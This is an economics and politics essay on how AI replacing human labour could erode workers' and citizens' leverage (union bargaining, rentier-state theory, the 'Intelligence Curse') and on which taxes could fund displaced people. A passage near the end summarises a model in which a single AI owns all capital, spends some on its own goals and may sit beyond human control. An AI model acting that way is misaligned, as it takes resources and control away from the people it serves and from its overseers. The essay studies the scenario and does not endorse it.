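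The strikers did well on pay. The union values the deal at 40.84 million won (about $30,000) per member for the year, and 61.5% of those who voted approved it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*. They won much less on robots. None of the reported terms lets the union block them, but Hyundai agreed to share information about new technology and to work with the union in responding to changes in the industry. It will also hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028, equal to about 1.3% of the union's 39,638 members.

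The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) reports that Hyundai plans to start using humanoid robots at its factory in the US state of Georgia in 2028, then gradually introduce them at its other factories. A strike in Korea doesn't stop production in Georgia, and if the robots work well there, the Korean union will have less bargaining power by the time they reach Korea. Its members may still have been sensible to choose pay over a veto on the robots, since workers close to retirement will have left before the robots arrive.

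Other unions have had mixed results. American nurses got some hospitals to negotiate over AI systems that help set staffing levels, but couldn't stop hospitals from using them, as Hsu (2026) reports in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*. Electricians are gaining from AI because data centres need so much wiring, and their union has asked its 900,000 members to lobby against any moratorium on building the centres. The leaders of Oakland, California, have to face voters as well as strikers, unlike Hyundai's managers. City workers there voted by 94.1% to authorise a strike, then won a three-year agreement that requires the city to retrain or move people whose jobs are at risk from automation instead of dismissing them, according to Newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία* (2026).

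### Why it pays to invest in people

Losing workers can cost an employer a lot even if nobody strikes. Henry Ford's car company employed about 13,600 people at a time in 1913, and more than 50,000 left that year, a turnover of 370%. In January 1914 Ford roughly doubled basic pay to $5 a day for workers who qualified, and turnover fell to 54% that year, according to figures the economists Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers published in 1987.

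The state can profit from its people's skills through taxes. Suppose it spends $50,000 on extra schooling for somebody who then earns $8,000 more a year for 40 years. If it taxes the increase at 30%, it gets back $2,400 a year, an annual return of a little over 3.5% over the 40 years. If machines did all the work, the schooling might still improve that person's life, but the state would get no money back.

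States have also wanted healthy soldiers. Britain's army turned away large numbers of volunteers as unfit during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. The resulting alarm helped persuade Parliament to let councils provide school meals in 1906 and to require medical inspections of schoolchildren a year later.

Governments have educated children to make them obedient as well as productive. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that states in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after violent internal conflicts, hoping to teach children to obey. Kulveit and colleagues cite her work as evidence that states educate people because they depend on them. It supports the claim, but these states depended more on people's obedience than on their skills. A state with enough surveillance and robot police could do without either.

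### Taxes and soldiers in return for a say

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built modern states largely by preparing for war. War required money and men, most of which other people controlled. Rulers who tried to seize them met resistance, so they bargained, and the people who paid gained rights and assemblies in return. In 1297, for example, Edward I of England needed money for his wars and had to promise not to levy certain taxes without the common assent of the realm.

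The political scientist Margaret Levi explained in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) why a selfish ruler might seek a parliament's consent to taxes. Suppose a king can raise £100,000 a year by force but must spend £40,000 of it on collectors and troops. If a parliament approves the tax and people mostly pay it willingly, collecting the same amount costs only £10,000, so consent is worth £30,000 a year to him. Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance. People choose to pay because they expect the ruler to keep his side of the bargain and other people to pay too, but they know the ruler may punish those who don't.

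Many rulers taxed people and sent them to war without giving them any say, as Russia's rulers did with peasants for centuries. Tilly argues that where there was little trade, rulers relied on landlords to extract taxes and soldiers from the peasants, whereas in commercial regions they had to bargain with merchants. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Lien made a more precise version of this argument in 1985. A merchant can hide his money or take it abroad, so a ruler who wants to tax it has to offer him something in return. The ruler has less need to bargain with a farmer, who can't move his field. On this account, people gain representation because their wealth is hard to seize, not merely because they pay tax.

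The connection between military service and the vote is also imperfect. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men in 1918, after millions had fought. But the Netherlands, which stayed neutral, had given it to all men the year before.

In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found no sign that countries became more democratic when taxes rose relative to income, but they tended to when taxes rose relative to government spending on services. People seem to object more to getting poor value for their taxes than to taxation itself, so a government that taxes little and spends generously would be fairly safe from demands for a vote.

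### The rentier state

Oil revenue can let a government spend heavily without taxing its people much. Writing about Iran in 1970, Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for a country that regularly receives large rents from abroad. Iran's government could spend this way because foreigners paid for the oil.

Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in *The Rentier State* (1987). Beblawi added that only a few people produce the rent, most people only share it out or spend it, and the government is its main recipient. Luciani contrasted states that have to help their economies produce something to tax with states that mainly hand out money from abroad. He set the dividing line at 40% of revenue from oil or other foreign sources.

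In Ross's summary of the theory, oil can keep a government in power by letting it hold taxes down, buy loyalty with jobs and subsidies, and pay for police and soldiers. Oil wealth can also leave a country without the educated workforce and independent trades that tend to produce demands for democracy elsewhere.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data from the same 113 countries and years to compare each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its oil exports five years earlier, relative to the size of its economy. Ross allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. The pattern also held outside the Middle East.

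Such comparisons can mislead because oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. For example, a country might score 3 both before and after it finds oil, while a neighbour without oil has always scored 8. Comparing the two countries would suggest that oil lowers the score by five points, even though the first country's score did not change after it found oil.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked 168 countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Their data went back as far as 1800, so they could observe many countries before they found oil. They also compared resource-rich countries with resource-poor neighbours to account for changes across the region. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some tests suggested a small benefit to democracy.

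Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo had averaged over two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and got the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely after the nationalisations, but not before.

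This reply is persuasive because the theory is about money that reaches the government, and before the 1970s much oil money didn't. But it leaves only a few decades of evidence, most of it about whether dictatorships survive. There is much less evidence that oil destroys established democracies. Drago and Laine, two writers on AI, cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti. It found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

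Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived resource wealth. It had been a stable democracy with a competent bureaucracy for decades when oil companies found the Ekofisk field in 1969, and it remained one. Botswana had been independent for only a year when geologists found diamonds there in 1967, but it kept holding competitive elections. Venezuela is a reason not to rely too much on such cases. It had oil and competitive elections for forty years from 1958, but then its democracy broke down.

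Governments that don't need taxes can also differ greatly in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource rents of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Each country had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s, so elections don't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power during one in 1970.

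### The Intelligence Curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states, companies and other large organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. AI that can replace human labour would remove the first reason and weaken the second. States and companies would then stop investing in people because the investment would no longer bring a return.

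Drago and Laine argue that people's preference for a human in some jobs won't protect those jobs unless somebody pays for the work. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but if they have no income and the state gains nothing by educating children, that preference alone won't fund a school.

Drago and Laine expect the curse to be stronger than the one in oil states. Unlike AI, oil runs out, so even Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. An oil state also needs human soldiers, police and officials, whom AI and robots could replace.

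They think a country can escape either by having institutions strong enough to share out the proceeds, as Norway did, or by keeping its economy varied enough to need its people. They don't rely on the threat of revolt, which worked in Oman, because a ruler can take back concessions and AI would make revolts easier to detect and suppress.

The argument depends on incentives eventually overcoming laws and customs. For historical support, Drago and Laine cite *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes and colleagues, 2024), which argues that competition forces states to adopt whatever social structure suits the technology of the time. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everybody else. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became more widely spread. The pattern is suggestive, but a few examples from ancient history aren't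 enough to establish how reliably or quickly technology has this effect.

Drago and Laine also argue that a state which taxed AI companies to support its people could fall behind states that didn't. How far behind depends on what it promises. For example, two economies run by machines might each be able to grow by 20% a year if they reinvested everything. If one of them gives its people a tenth of its output every year, it grows by 18%, and after 30 years it is about 40% smaller than its rival. If it instead fixes the payment at a tenth of the first year's output, the payment soon becomes a tiny share of the economy, and the country never falls more than 10% behind. Competition is therefore a much better argument against giving people a constant share of output than against guaranteeing them a decent living.

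### Who owns AI, and whether it can leave

The comparison with oil is weakest on ownership. In most oil states the government owns the oil and receives the money directly. Private companies own the leading AI systems, so a government has to tax them to get a share of the money. Andersen and Ross present evidence that oil began to protect dictators only once governments controlled the profits. A country that nationalised its AI companies would resemble an oil state more closely than one that taxed them.

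Private ownership may even improve government. In *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal compared five former Soviet republics and argued that private domestic ownership of oil tends to produce better tax systems, because companies and governments each need the other to stick to clear rules. This is Tilly's bargain, but made by companies instead of citizens. A government that needs money from AI companies has a reason to listen to them that it doesn't have for listening to a former bookkeeper.

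AI is also much easier to move than an oil field, because a company can build its next data centre in another country or book its profits there. By Bates and Lien's reasoning, this gives AI companies more influence over governments than most taxpayers have ever had. Once a company has built a data centre and its power supply, its threat to leave is less convincing, although it can still ship out the chips. Governments therefore have the least bargaining power when they are competing for new investment, as many are now.

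Drago and Laine suggest watching where state revenue comes from. They put oil's share at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Taxes on all companies' profits supply about 12% in the average OECD country, so the typical rich country is well below Luciani's 40% threshold.

Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large windfall from oil, but its example is less reassuring about AI. Norwegians went on working and paying tax, and the state still needed them to run the schools, the army and the oil industry itself. Norway's experience is therefore not evidence of what happens when a state no longer needs the work or taxes of the people who receive the windfall.

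### Voting without working

The most obvious objection is that people who lose their jobs keep their votes, so a politician who wants to win an election has to please unemployed voters as much as employed ones.

Votes seem to matter even when the voters have little economic power. American women gained the vote at different times in different states, and few married women had paid jobs at the time. Grant Miller used these differences in timing in a 2008 study and found that local spending on public health rose by about a third soon after women could vote, while child deaths fell by 8% to 15%. In Brazil, many people with little schooling used to spoil their ballot papers by mistake. In the 1998 election, only municipalities above a certain size used electronic machines, which were easier to understand, so Thomas Fujiwara could compare places on either side of the cut-off. He found in 2015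 that the machines had in effect given the vote to about a tenth of the electorate. He also found that states where more people used them went on to spend more on health care, and that fewer poorly educated mothers there had underweight babies.

Retired people are another encouraging example. Rich countries spend around 8% of GDP on public pensions, and older people vote in large numbers. In the 2024 American presidential election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with fewer than half of those under 25.

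Pensioners have other advantages that people replaced by AI might lack. Most people think pensioners have a strong claim to support because they paid in while they were working. Workers also have a selfish reason to keep pensions generous, since they expect to grow old themselves. In an automated economy, the owners of machines wouldn't have the same reason to support people who had lost their jobs, because they wouldn't expect to end up in that position.

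Drago and Laine answer the objection by arguing that citizens have bargaining power because leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people". In 2000, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson similarly proposed that elites in nineteenth-century western Europe extended the vote because they feared revolution. In their account, a promise of higher spending alone wouldn't have calmed the poor, since the rich could have broken it once the danger passed. If they are right, elites would have one less reason not to take the vote back once people could no longer threaten revolution.

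However, a right can outlast the reason for granting it. Parties, courts and habits grow up around elections, and a politician who tried to abolish elections would need many other people to cooperate. Human officials count the votes, and human soldiers decide whether to obey a president who refuses to leave office. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people demonstrated against the East German government. The security forces that had gathered to stop them held back, and the government fell soon afterwards.

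Automating the jobs of police, soldiers and election officials is more dangerous to democracy than automating bookkeeping. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't antagonise its police and soldiers too badly as long as they are people, because they may refuse orders or help to overthrow it. Machines that obeyed whoever controlled them would remove that check. Voters would be in a much stronger position if they lost their own jobs but kept human police, soldiers and election officials than if the reverse happened. Software may well replace many office workers before robots can replace an army, which would give voters some years to decide who may give orders to the robots.

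### Relying on goodwill

People with power may also care about others. Some rich people give away fortunes, and governments send aid to foreigners who can't vote for them and pay them no tax. Drago and Laine's claim that powerful actors don't look after people "out of the goodness of their heart" is therefore too strong.

Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much governments will give out of goodwill alone. The OECD's main donor countries gave 0.33% of their national income in 2024, and some of that served their own interests. If output became a hundred times larger, the same percentage would equal about a third of those countries' current income, which could keep many people comfortable. But donors can easily withdraw aid. The United States, for many years the largest donor, closed its main aid agency in July 2025, and the people abroad who had relied on it could not vote against the decision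 or withhold anything in response.

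## Which taxes could replace taxes on work

Displaced workers would be safer relying on a legal right to support than on other people's goodwill. But such a right needs funding, and taxes on work can provide less of it as labour's share of income falls.

Korinek and Lockwood divide the problem into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the producing but people still do most of the consuming, so the state can tax what people buy. In the second, AI systems also absorb most of what they produce, for example by building more data centres, and the state has to tax their capital directly. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to a note in Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026), which adds that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.)

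### Taxing what people buy

American taxes come to about 25% of GDP, and consumption is about two thirds of income, so a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all other taxes. The highest standard rate of value added tax (VAT) in the European Union is Hungary's 27%.

The 37.5% sounds worse than it is, because sellers add a consumption tax to the price, while a wage tax comes out of the wage. Goods priced at $1,000 would cost $1,375, and the $375 of tax is 27% of what the buyer pays. A worker who earns $1,375 and spends it all would be equally well off if the state took 27% of her wage and left shop prices alone. In general,

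equivalent wage tax = c ÷ (1 + c)

where c is the consumption tax rate. Americans already pay about this much on work, since Acemoglu and colleagues put the effective rate at 25.5% to 33.5%.

A consumption tax also reaches money that people saved before it began. Suppose a retired man has $1.375 million when the tax arrives. He can now buy only $1 million of goods, the same as if the state had imposed a one-time levy of 27% on his savings. Waiting doesn't help him, because if he invests the money at 5% for ten years, he can buy $1.63 million of goods under either the consumption tax or the levy. A constant consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth, both at the same rate. As wages shrink, the levy on wealth accounts for more of the revenue.

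Governments rarely impose such a levy openly because it looks like expropriation and investors would doubt any promise never to repeat it. A new consumption tax has the same effect less visibly, which is hard on retired people who already paid income tax on the wages they saved.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which nobody works and all income comes from capital. A very high consumption tax could then make people almost equal without discouraging saving, because the same rate would apply whenever they spent their money. Suppose one person's machines earn her $100,000 a year, another person owns nothing, and neither saves. If the state taxes purchases at 900% and divides the revenue equally between them, the owner ends up with $55,000 of goods and the other person with $45,000.

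No government could get close to 900%. People would buy on the black market, or retire to a country without the tax. They would also do more things themselves instead of paying for them, especially if they had no jobs to go to. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of washing dishes by hand, which a consumption tax makes cheaper relative to owning a dishwasher. They suggest that governments might eventually charge higher rates on things that are hard to buy secretly, such as digital services. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that such refinements would be worth the complexity. He also finds the shift less dramatic than they do, because most rich countries already have a VAT, and American tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households.

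### When displaced workers stop buying

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that high unemployment would reduce consumption as well as wages, so the two main sources of tax revenue could shrink together. Suppose a company replaces a worker who earned $50,000 and spent all of it, and the money goes to an owner who spends $20,000 and saves $30,000. With a 37.5% consumption tax added to prices, the revenue from this spending falls from about $13,600 to about $5,500.

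The state may still collect the rest of the revenue later. If the owner's $30,000 grows at 5% for 20 years and she then spends it, the state collects about $21,700, which is worth $8,200 today at the same rate of interest. The two payments together are worth what the state used to get from the worker. A government could borrow in the meantime, but lenders would have to believe that the owner would eventually spend the money in the country. If she only ever reinvested it, the state would never collect this revenue.

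A more familiar objection is that consumption taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. A household with an income of $30,000 that spends it all would pay about $8,200 in tax, or 27% of its income. A household with an income of $300,000 that spends half would pay about $40,900, or 14%.

A payment to every household can reverse this. If each one also receives $10,000, the poorer household spends $40,000 and pays $10,900 in tax. Subtracting the payment leaves a net tax of $900, or 3% of its income. The richer household pays a net 10%, even if it saves the whole payment. But the payments use up revenue, so the tax rate would have to be well above 37.5% to fund everything else as well. Korinek and Lockwood mention another remedy, which is to tax each household's income minus its net saving, at rates that rise with that amount.

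Neither remedy affects unspent fortunes. A billionaire who lives modestly would pay little tax and could still use his wealth to influence politics.

### Taxing the return on savings

Economists often advise against taxing the normal return to capital, because such a tax penalises people more the longer they save. Suppose somebody saves $1,000 at 5% interest. Without tax, she has $4,322 after 30 years. A 40% tax on the interest lowers her return to 3%, leaving her with $2,427, which is 44% less. If she had spent the money after one year, the same tax would have cost her about 2%. A consumption tax that takes a constant 27% of her money takes the same share whenever she spends it, so saving for 30 years still multiplies what she can buy by 4.3.

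Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, replacing a tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax and adjusting the wage tax can leave everybody at least as well off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that nobody's earning power changes over time relative to anyone else's. Medical students often meet neither condition, because they can't borrow freely against their future pay and their earning power will rise faster than most people's. Some prominent experts also disagree with exempting the normal return, including Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, who in 2011 recommended taxing capital income without that exemption.

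Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return if evasion or other practical problems limit the consumption tax. When ownership is very unequal, a small tax on the normal return redistributes a good deal and barely affects saving. Weinzierl adds that most countries tax dividends, interest and profits despite the theory. He thinks this is partly because such taxes make people more willing to accept the economic system, and that this benefit would grow if AI made its owners enormously rich.

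Economic rents are a better target, because taxing them doesn't discourage anything. If the state taxes the rent from a bare plot of land, the plot is still there, and the landlord still wants the highest-paying tenant. Korinek and Lockwood list radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, deposits of rare earths and unique datasets as other possible sources of taxable rent. They also include the monopoly profits that AI companies may earn if only a few survive.

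Rents are hard to identify, though. Suppose investors put $100 million into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail and one brings in $1.2 billion. The investors make only $200 million overall, so the winner's $1.1 billion profit overstates the rent. If the state took half of that profit and refunded none of the losses, the investors would get back only $650 million of their $1 billion and would have little reason to finance the next ten companies. If it also refunded half of the losses, it would collect $100 million, half of the investors' overall profit. Governments rarely refund losses so generously. Similarly, a tax on known rare earth deposits may discourage people from looking for new ones.

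### Taxing the machine or what it makes

Many proposed AI taxes apply to the most visible things, such as robots, computing power or tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write). How much damage such a tax does depends mainly on who pays it. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what consumers buy but not what firms use for production. Economists call this the production-efficiency result.

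For example, suppose a café can pay a clerk $100 to draw up the staff rota or pay $90 for software to do it. A 20% tax on the software raises its price to $108, so the café keeps the clerk. If the clerk could have earned $100 elsewhere by producing something worth $100, the economy loses $10 and the state collects nothing from the tax. A tax on coffee would have raised money without affecting how the café draws up its rota.

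The example assumes that the clerk can find another job. If she would otherwise be unemployed, the economy gains from keeping her at work, and the state also keeps the tax on her wages. The case against taxing firms' software is therefore weakest when displaced workers can't find other jobs, which is the situation people worry about most.

Korinek and Lockwood apply this result to the proposed taxes. Robot taxes and compute taxes (taxes on computing power or hardware) mostly fall on equipment that firms use in production, such as a factory's robots, so they discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Taxes on tokens, robot services and digital services are consumption taxes if only final users pay them, as when a family pays a tax on its robot cleaning service. These taxes are suitable while people still do the consuming.

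Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that a compute tax is "about as bad as a tax can be" by economists' usual standards. He concedes that it might make sense to somebody who simply wants less AI. This concession matters, since some people want to slow AI down because they think it is dangerous, and Korinek and Lockwood leave such dangers out of their analysis.

Irwin and colleagues favour a token tax, a percentage surcharge on what an AI provider bills. At 10%, a provider that charges $1 would owe ten cents. Because an AI company could misreport how many tokens it sells, they would have the companies that rent out computing power check the number. If that failed, these companies would apply a rate based on average use and, as a last resort, audit the model itself. People who run a model on their own computers could still escape the tax, a problem that Irwin and colleagues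 list for further research.

They also argue that taxes on AI should remove firms' incentive to replace workers with lightly taxed machines. But they follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting business use from the token tax. The exemption protects investment, but it doesn't protect workers, since a bank that replaced a thousand clerks with AI would pay no token tax.

### A small tax on robots

The production-efficiency result also requires the state to have good enough taxes on people. In principle, the state could let firms automate freely and then compensate the bookkeepers who lose out. But although it can see that someone earns little, it can't easily tell whether a machine took her job. A robot tax helps workers who lose out from automation without the state having to identify them, because it slows the fall in demand for the work that robots can do.

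In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) model workers who choose between routine and non-routine occupations early in life and can't switch later. When robots get cheaper, older routine workers are stuck, so a tax on robots is worthwhile until they retire. Young people can avoid routine occupations, so once the older workers have retired, the best robot tax is zero.

Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, estimate the best rate from evidence on how industrial robots affected American wages. They get between 1% and 3.7%. They also show that the best rate may fall as automation goes further, even if inequality rises. So there is a respectable case for a small robot tax, but these models don't support one large enough to replace taxes on wages. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that young people have a safe occupation to choose, which may not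 hold for AI. (Some economists would also tax robots to steer inventors towards tools that workers can use, which is a separate argument.)

### If AI systems keep what they produce

Consumption taxes work less well as people's consumption falls as a share of output. In the earlier example, where output grew by 10% a year and consumption by 2%, consumption fell to 7% of output after 30 years. To collect 25% of output, the state would need a consumption tax of over 300%. A 20% tax would match its original revenue, because people would consume more than before. Public services needn't collapse, but people would get almost none of the new wealth.

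Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme version in which a single AI owns all the capital. It spends some of its resources on its own goals, which people neither benefit from nor can tax. The state takes a constant fraction of the rest and gives it to people, who have no other income. Each year,

next year's capital = (1 − t) × (A − d) × this year's capital

where t is the tax rate, A is what one unit of capital turns into over a year, including whatever is left of the original unit, and d is what the AI spends on its own goals per unit of capital.

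They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since whatever the state takes now can't grow. Their answer is

best tax rate = 1 − β

where β is the human discount factor, which measures how much people value satisfaction next year compared with the same satisfaction now. With the commonly used value of 0.96, the best rate is 4%.

Suppose the AI starts the year with $100 billion of capital, which grows to $125 billion, and it spends $5 billion on its own goals. The state takes 4% of the remaining $120 billion, or $4.8 billion. The paper calls this a tax on capital income, but it works like an annual wealth tax because the taxed amount includes the original capital. The tax takes about a fifth of the $25 billion that the machines earned that year. After spending and tax, the AI's capital grows by about 15% a year, and people's consumption grows with it.

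The 4% depends on people caring about percentages, so that going from $10,000 to $20,000 improves somebody's life as much as going from $20,000 to $40,000. Korinek and Lockwood also give a more general formula:

best tax rate = 1 − β^s × R^(s−1)

R is the AI's growth factor before tax (1.2 in the example), and s measures how willing people are to accept less now in exchange for more later. The formula gives a tax rate of 4% when s is 1, and about 11% when s is 0.5, which Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic. The rate is higher because people who will be far richer later want more of the money now. In the example, the 11% tax would give them $12.7 billion a year at the start instead of $4.8 billion, but after about 14 years they would be consuming less than under the 4% tax.

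Several other assumptions matter at least as much. The AI in the model spends the same share on its own goals whatever the tax rate. If it responded to a higher tax by spending more before the state took its share, there would be less left to tax. The machines also never run short of land or energy, so capital can keep growing at the same rate. The state can only set one constant tax rate. If people could run the machines themselves, they could consume the same 4% without losing $5 billion to the AI's goals, so their capital would grow by 20% a year instead of 15%.

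The existing corporate income tax could be a starting point for such a tax, but it would need large changes. Companies can now deduct much of their investment immediately, so an AI-run company that earned $10 billion and spent it all on new chips might report no taxable profit.

The model's least believable assumption is that the AI pays the tax. Weinzierl asks why an AI beyond human control would "allow" people to tax it, and suspects that taxation would mean very little in such a world. The model makes more sense if a few people own the machines and already consume all they want. The state can then enforce the tax in the usual way, and Weinzierl sees little reason to worry about discouraging investment when everything is so abundant.

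### What American politicians have proposed

Politicians had many options by October 2026. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on things ranging from data centres' water to robotaxis. Existing tax law mostly favours AI investment. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and many American states exempt data centres from sales tax.

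*Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describes several plans that Democrats in Congress put forward in the summer of 2026. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the rates in Representative Greg Casar's token tax, and *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (Reason, 2026) gives the details of Senator Bernie Sanders's share levy.

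| Proposal | What companies would pay | What it mainly taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas's electricity tax | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour used by data centres above 1 megawatt | Something firms need to produce computing |
| Mark Warner's and Ron Wyden's limits on deductions | More tax in the early years, since they could no longer deduct data centre equipment immediately | The normal return on new equipment |
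| Ron Wyden's excise tax | A share of data centre operators' revenue | Computing, including what firms buy |
| Greg Casar's token tax | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more | AI services, including those firms buy |
| Bernie Sanders's share levy | Half of the shares in each large AI company | Existing capital |

None of these taxes meets Korinek and Lockwood's standards for the first stage, because none is limited to what people buy for themselves. Casar and his co-sponsors want to tax business use. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes the tax as a way to offset the tax break companies get for automating a job. Bill Gates, who also wants to tax tokens and robots, has argued that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", as Osmonbekov reports. They are right that the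 system favours machines, since American taxes on equipment are far lower than those on work. But a government could also reduce this bias by cutting taxes on wages.

Casar's tax rate would rise with unemployment. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax would raise little if AI replaced few workers and a lot if it replaced many. This is a sensible way to prepare for that uncertainty, although an ordinary recession would also push the rate up. For now, the sums are small. A 3% tax would require nearly $16 trillion of sales by AI companies to replace a tenth of the federal government's $4.7 trillion revenue. Salinas expects her electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, less than a thousandth of that revenue.

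Sanders's levy is in theory the most efficient, because a surprise tax on existing capital can't discourage investment that has already happened. But his bill would also give the government half of any shares the companies issued later. New investors in an AI company would therefore know that half the return would go to the state, which would discourage investment.

Taxes on robots and AI are also hard to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A tax on tokens has a similar problem, because the number of tokens in the same sentence varies by language and model. A tax on revenue avoids counting robots or tokens, but officials would have to decide how much of a company's revenue comes from AI. Casar's bill would also make companies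 pay for using open-weight models, which anybody can download, if they use them to reduce workforce costs, but few companies would volunteer that this was their reason.

ITIF argues that making firms pay to use AI would hurt small businesses most, since large technology companies can absorb the cost more easily. It would rather broaden existing taxes. Ending special subsidies for data centres has support from both sides of the debate. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, whose commentary Leddy quotes, predicts that demand is strong enough for companies to build the centres without them.

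### When the capital can leave

The most common political argument against taxing AI is that companies will go elsewhere. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, makes this argument in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), saying he would rather have decisions about AI made in America than in China. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) reports that AI firms facing resistance in the United States are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico. Leddy quotes Tax Foundation economists who warn that Warner's and Wyden's plans could push data centres abroad, because the plans wouldn't affect investment there.

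How much this matters depends on the size of the tax. A data centre that drew 1 gigawatt all year would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours and pay about $88 million under Salinas's tax. Such a centre costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip, so few companies would move one to another country to save $88 million a year. More would move to avoid a tax on half the return.

Buyers are much harder to move than data centres, so a government can tax what its people buy wherever the seller is. Irwin and colleagues want countries to tax tokens where people use them, not where the computers are, so that countries without AI companies also get some revenue. This would work for a family's chatbot subscription, but it would not have helped the country in the earlier example, where an insurer replaced a clerk with foreign AI, because businesses would be exempt. That government would have to tax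 the insurance policies, or whatever the insurer's owners bought with their extra profit.

It could also tax the foreign company's sales to businesses directly. If the AI company faces little competition and charges $45,000 for a service that costs it far less to provide, much of the price is rent. The insurer would go back to the clerk if the company charged more than about $50,000, so the foreign company might have to pay most of a modest tax itself. That makes the tax an exception to the advice against taxing firms' inputs.

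Several countries have tried something similar with digital services taxes on large technology companies. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019 and Britain a 2% tax in 2020. Most of the companies that pay these taxes are American, and the United States has threatened to retaliate. In June 2025 Canada abandoned its tax after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

An agreement between countries would be better than each acting alone, but it also depends on the cooperation of the country where most of the companies are based. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits, wherever they book them. In June 2025, after the US Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair, the other members of the G7 group of rich countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from much of the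 scheme.

Competition between countries would be fiercest over capital that grows as fast as in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage. Like the country that gave its people a tenth of its output every year, a country that taxed its AI capital at 4% a year would fall steadily behind a rival that didn't. If both started with the same amount of capital, the rival would have about 3.4 times as much after 30 years, even if no capital moved between them. Both countries' people could live well on the revenue from a 4% tax if both governments agreed to collect it, but each government would be afraid to tax first.

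## Replacing wages with transfers and shared ownership

Whichever taxes replaced taxes on work, the state would still need to get the revenue to people without wages. It could send them cash or make them part-owners of the machines. AI companies might also share their profits voluntarily.

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everybody, whether or not they work. Universal basic capital gives everybody a stake in productive assets and pays them what it earns. In a public wealth fund, the state owns the assets and decides how to use the returns. A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large.

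| | Who pays | Who controls the assets | What people receive | If AI growth disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxpayers | The existing owners | A set amount of cash | The promise stays the same, but revenue may not cover it |
| Universal basic capital | Companies that hand over shares, or taxpayers who buy them | Individuals, or fund managers acting for them | Dividends | Dividends are small |
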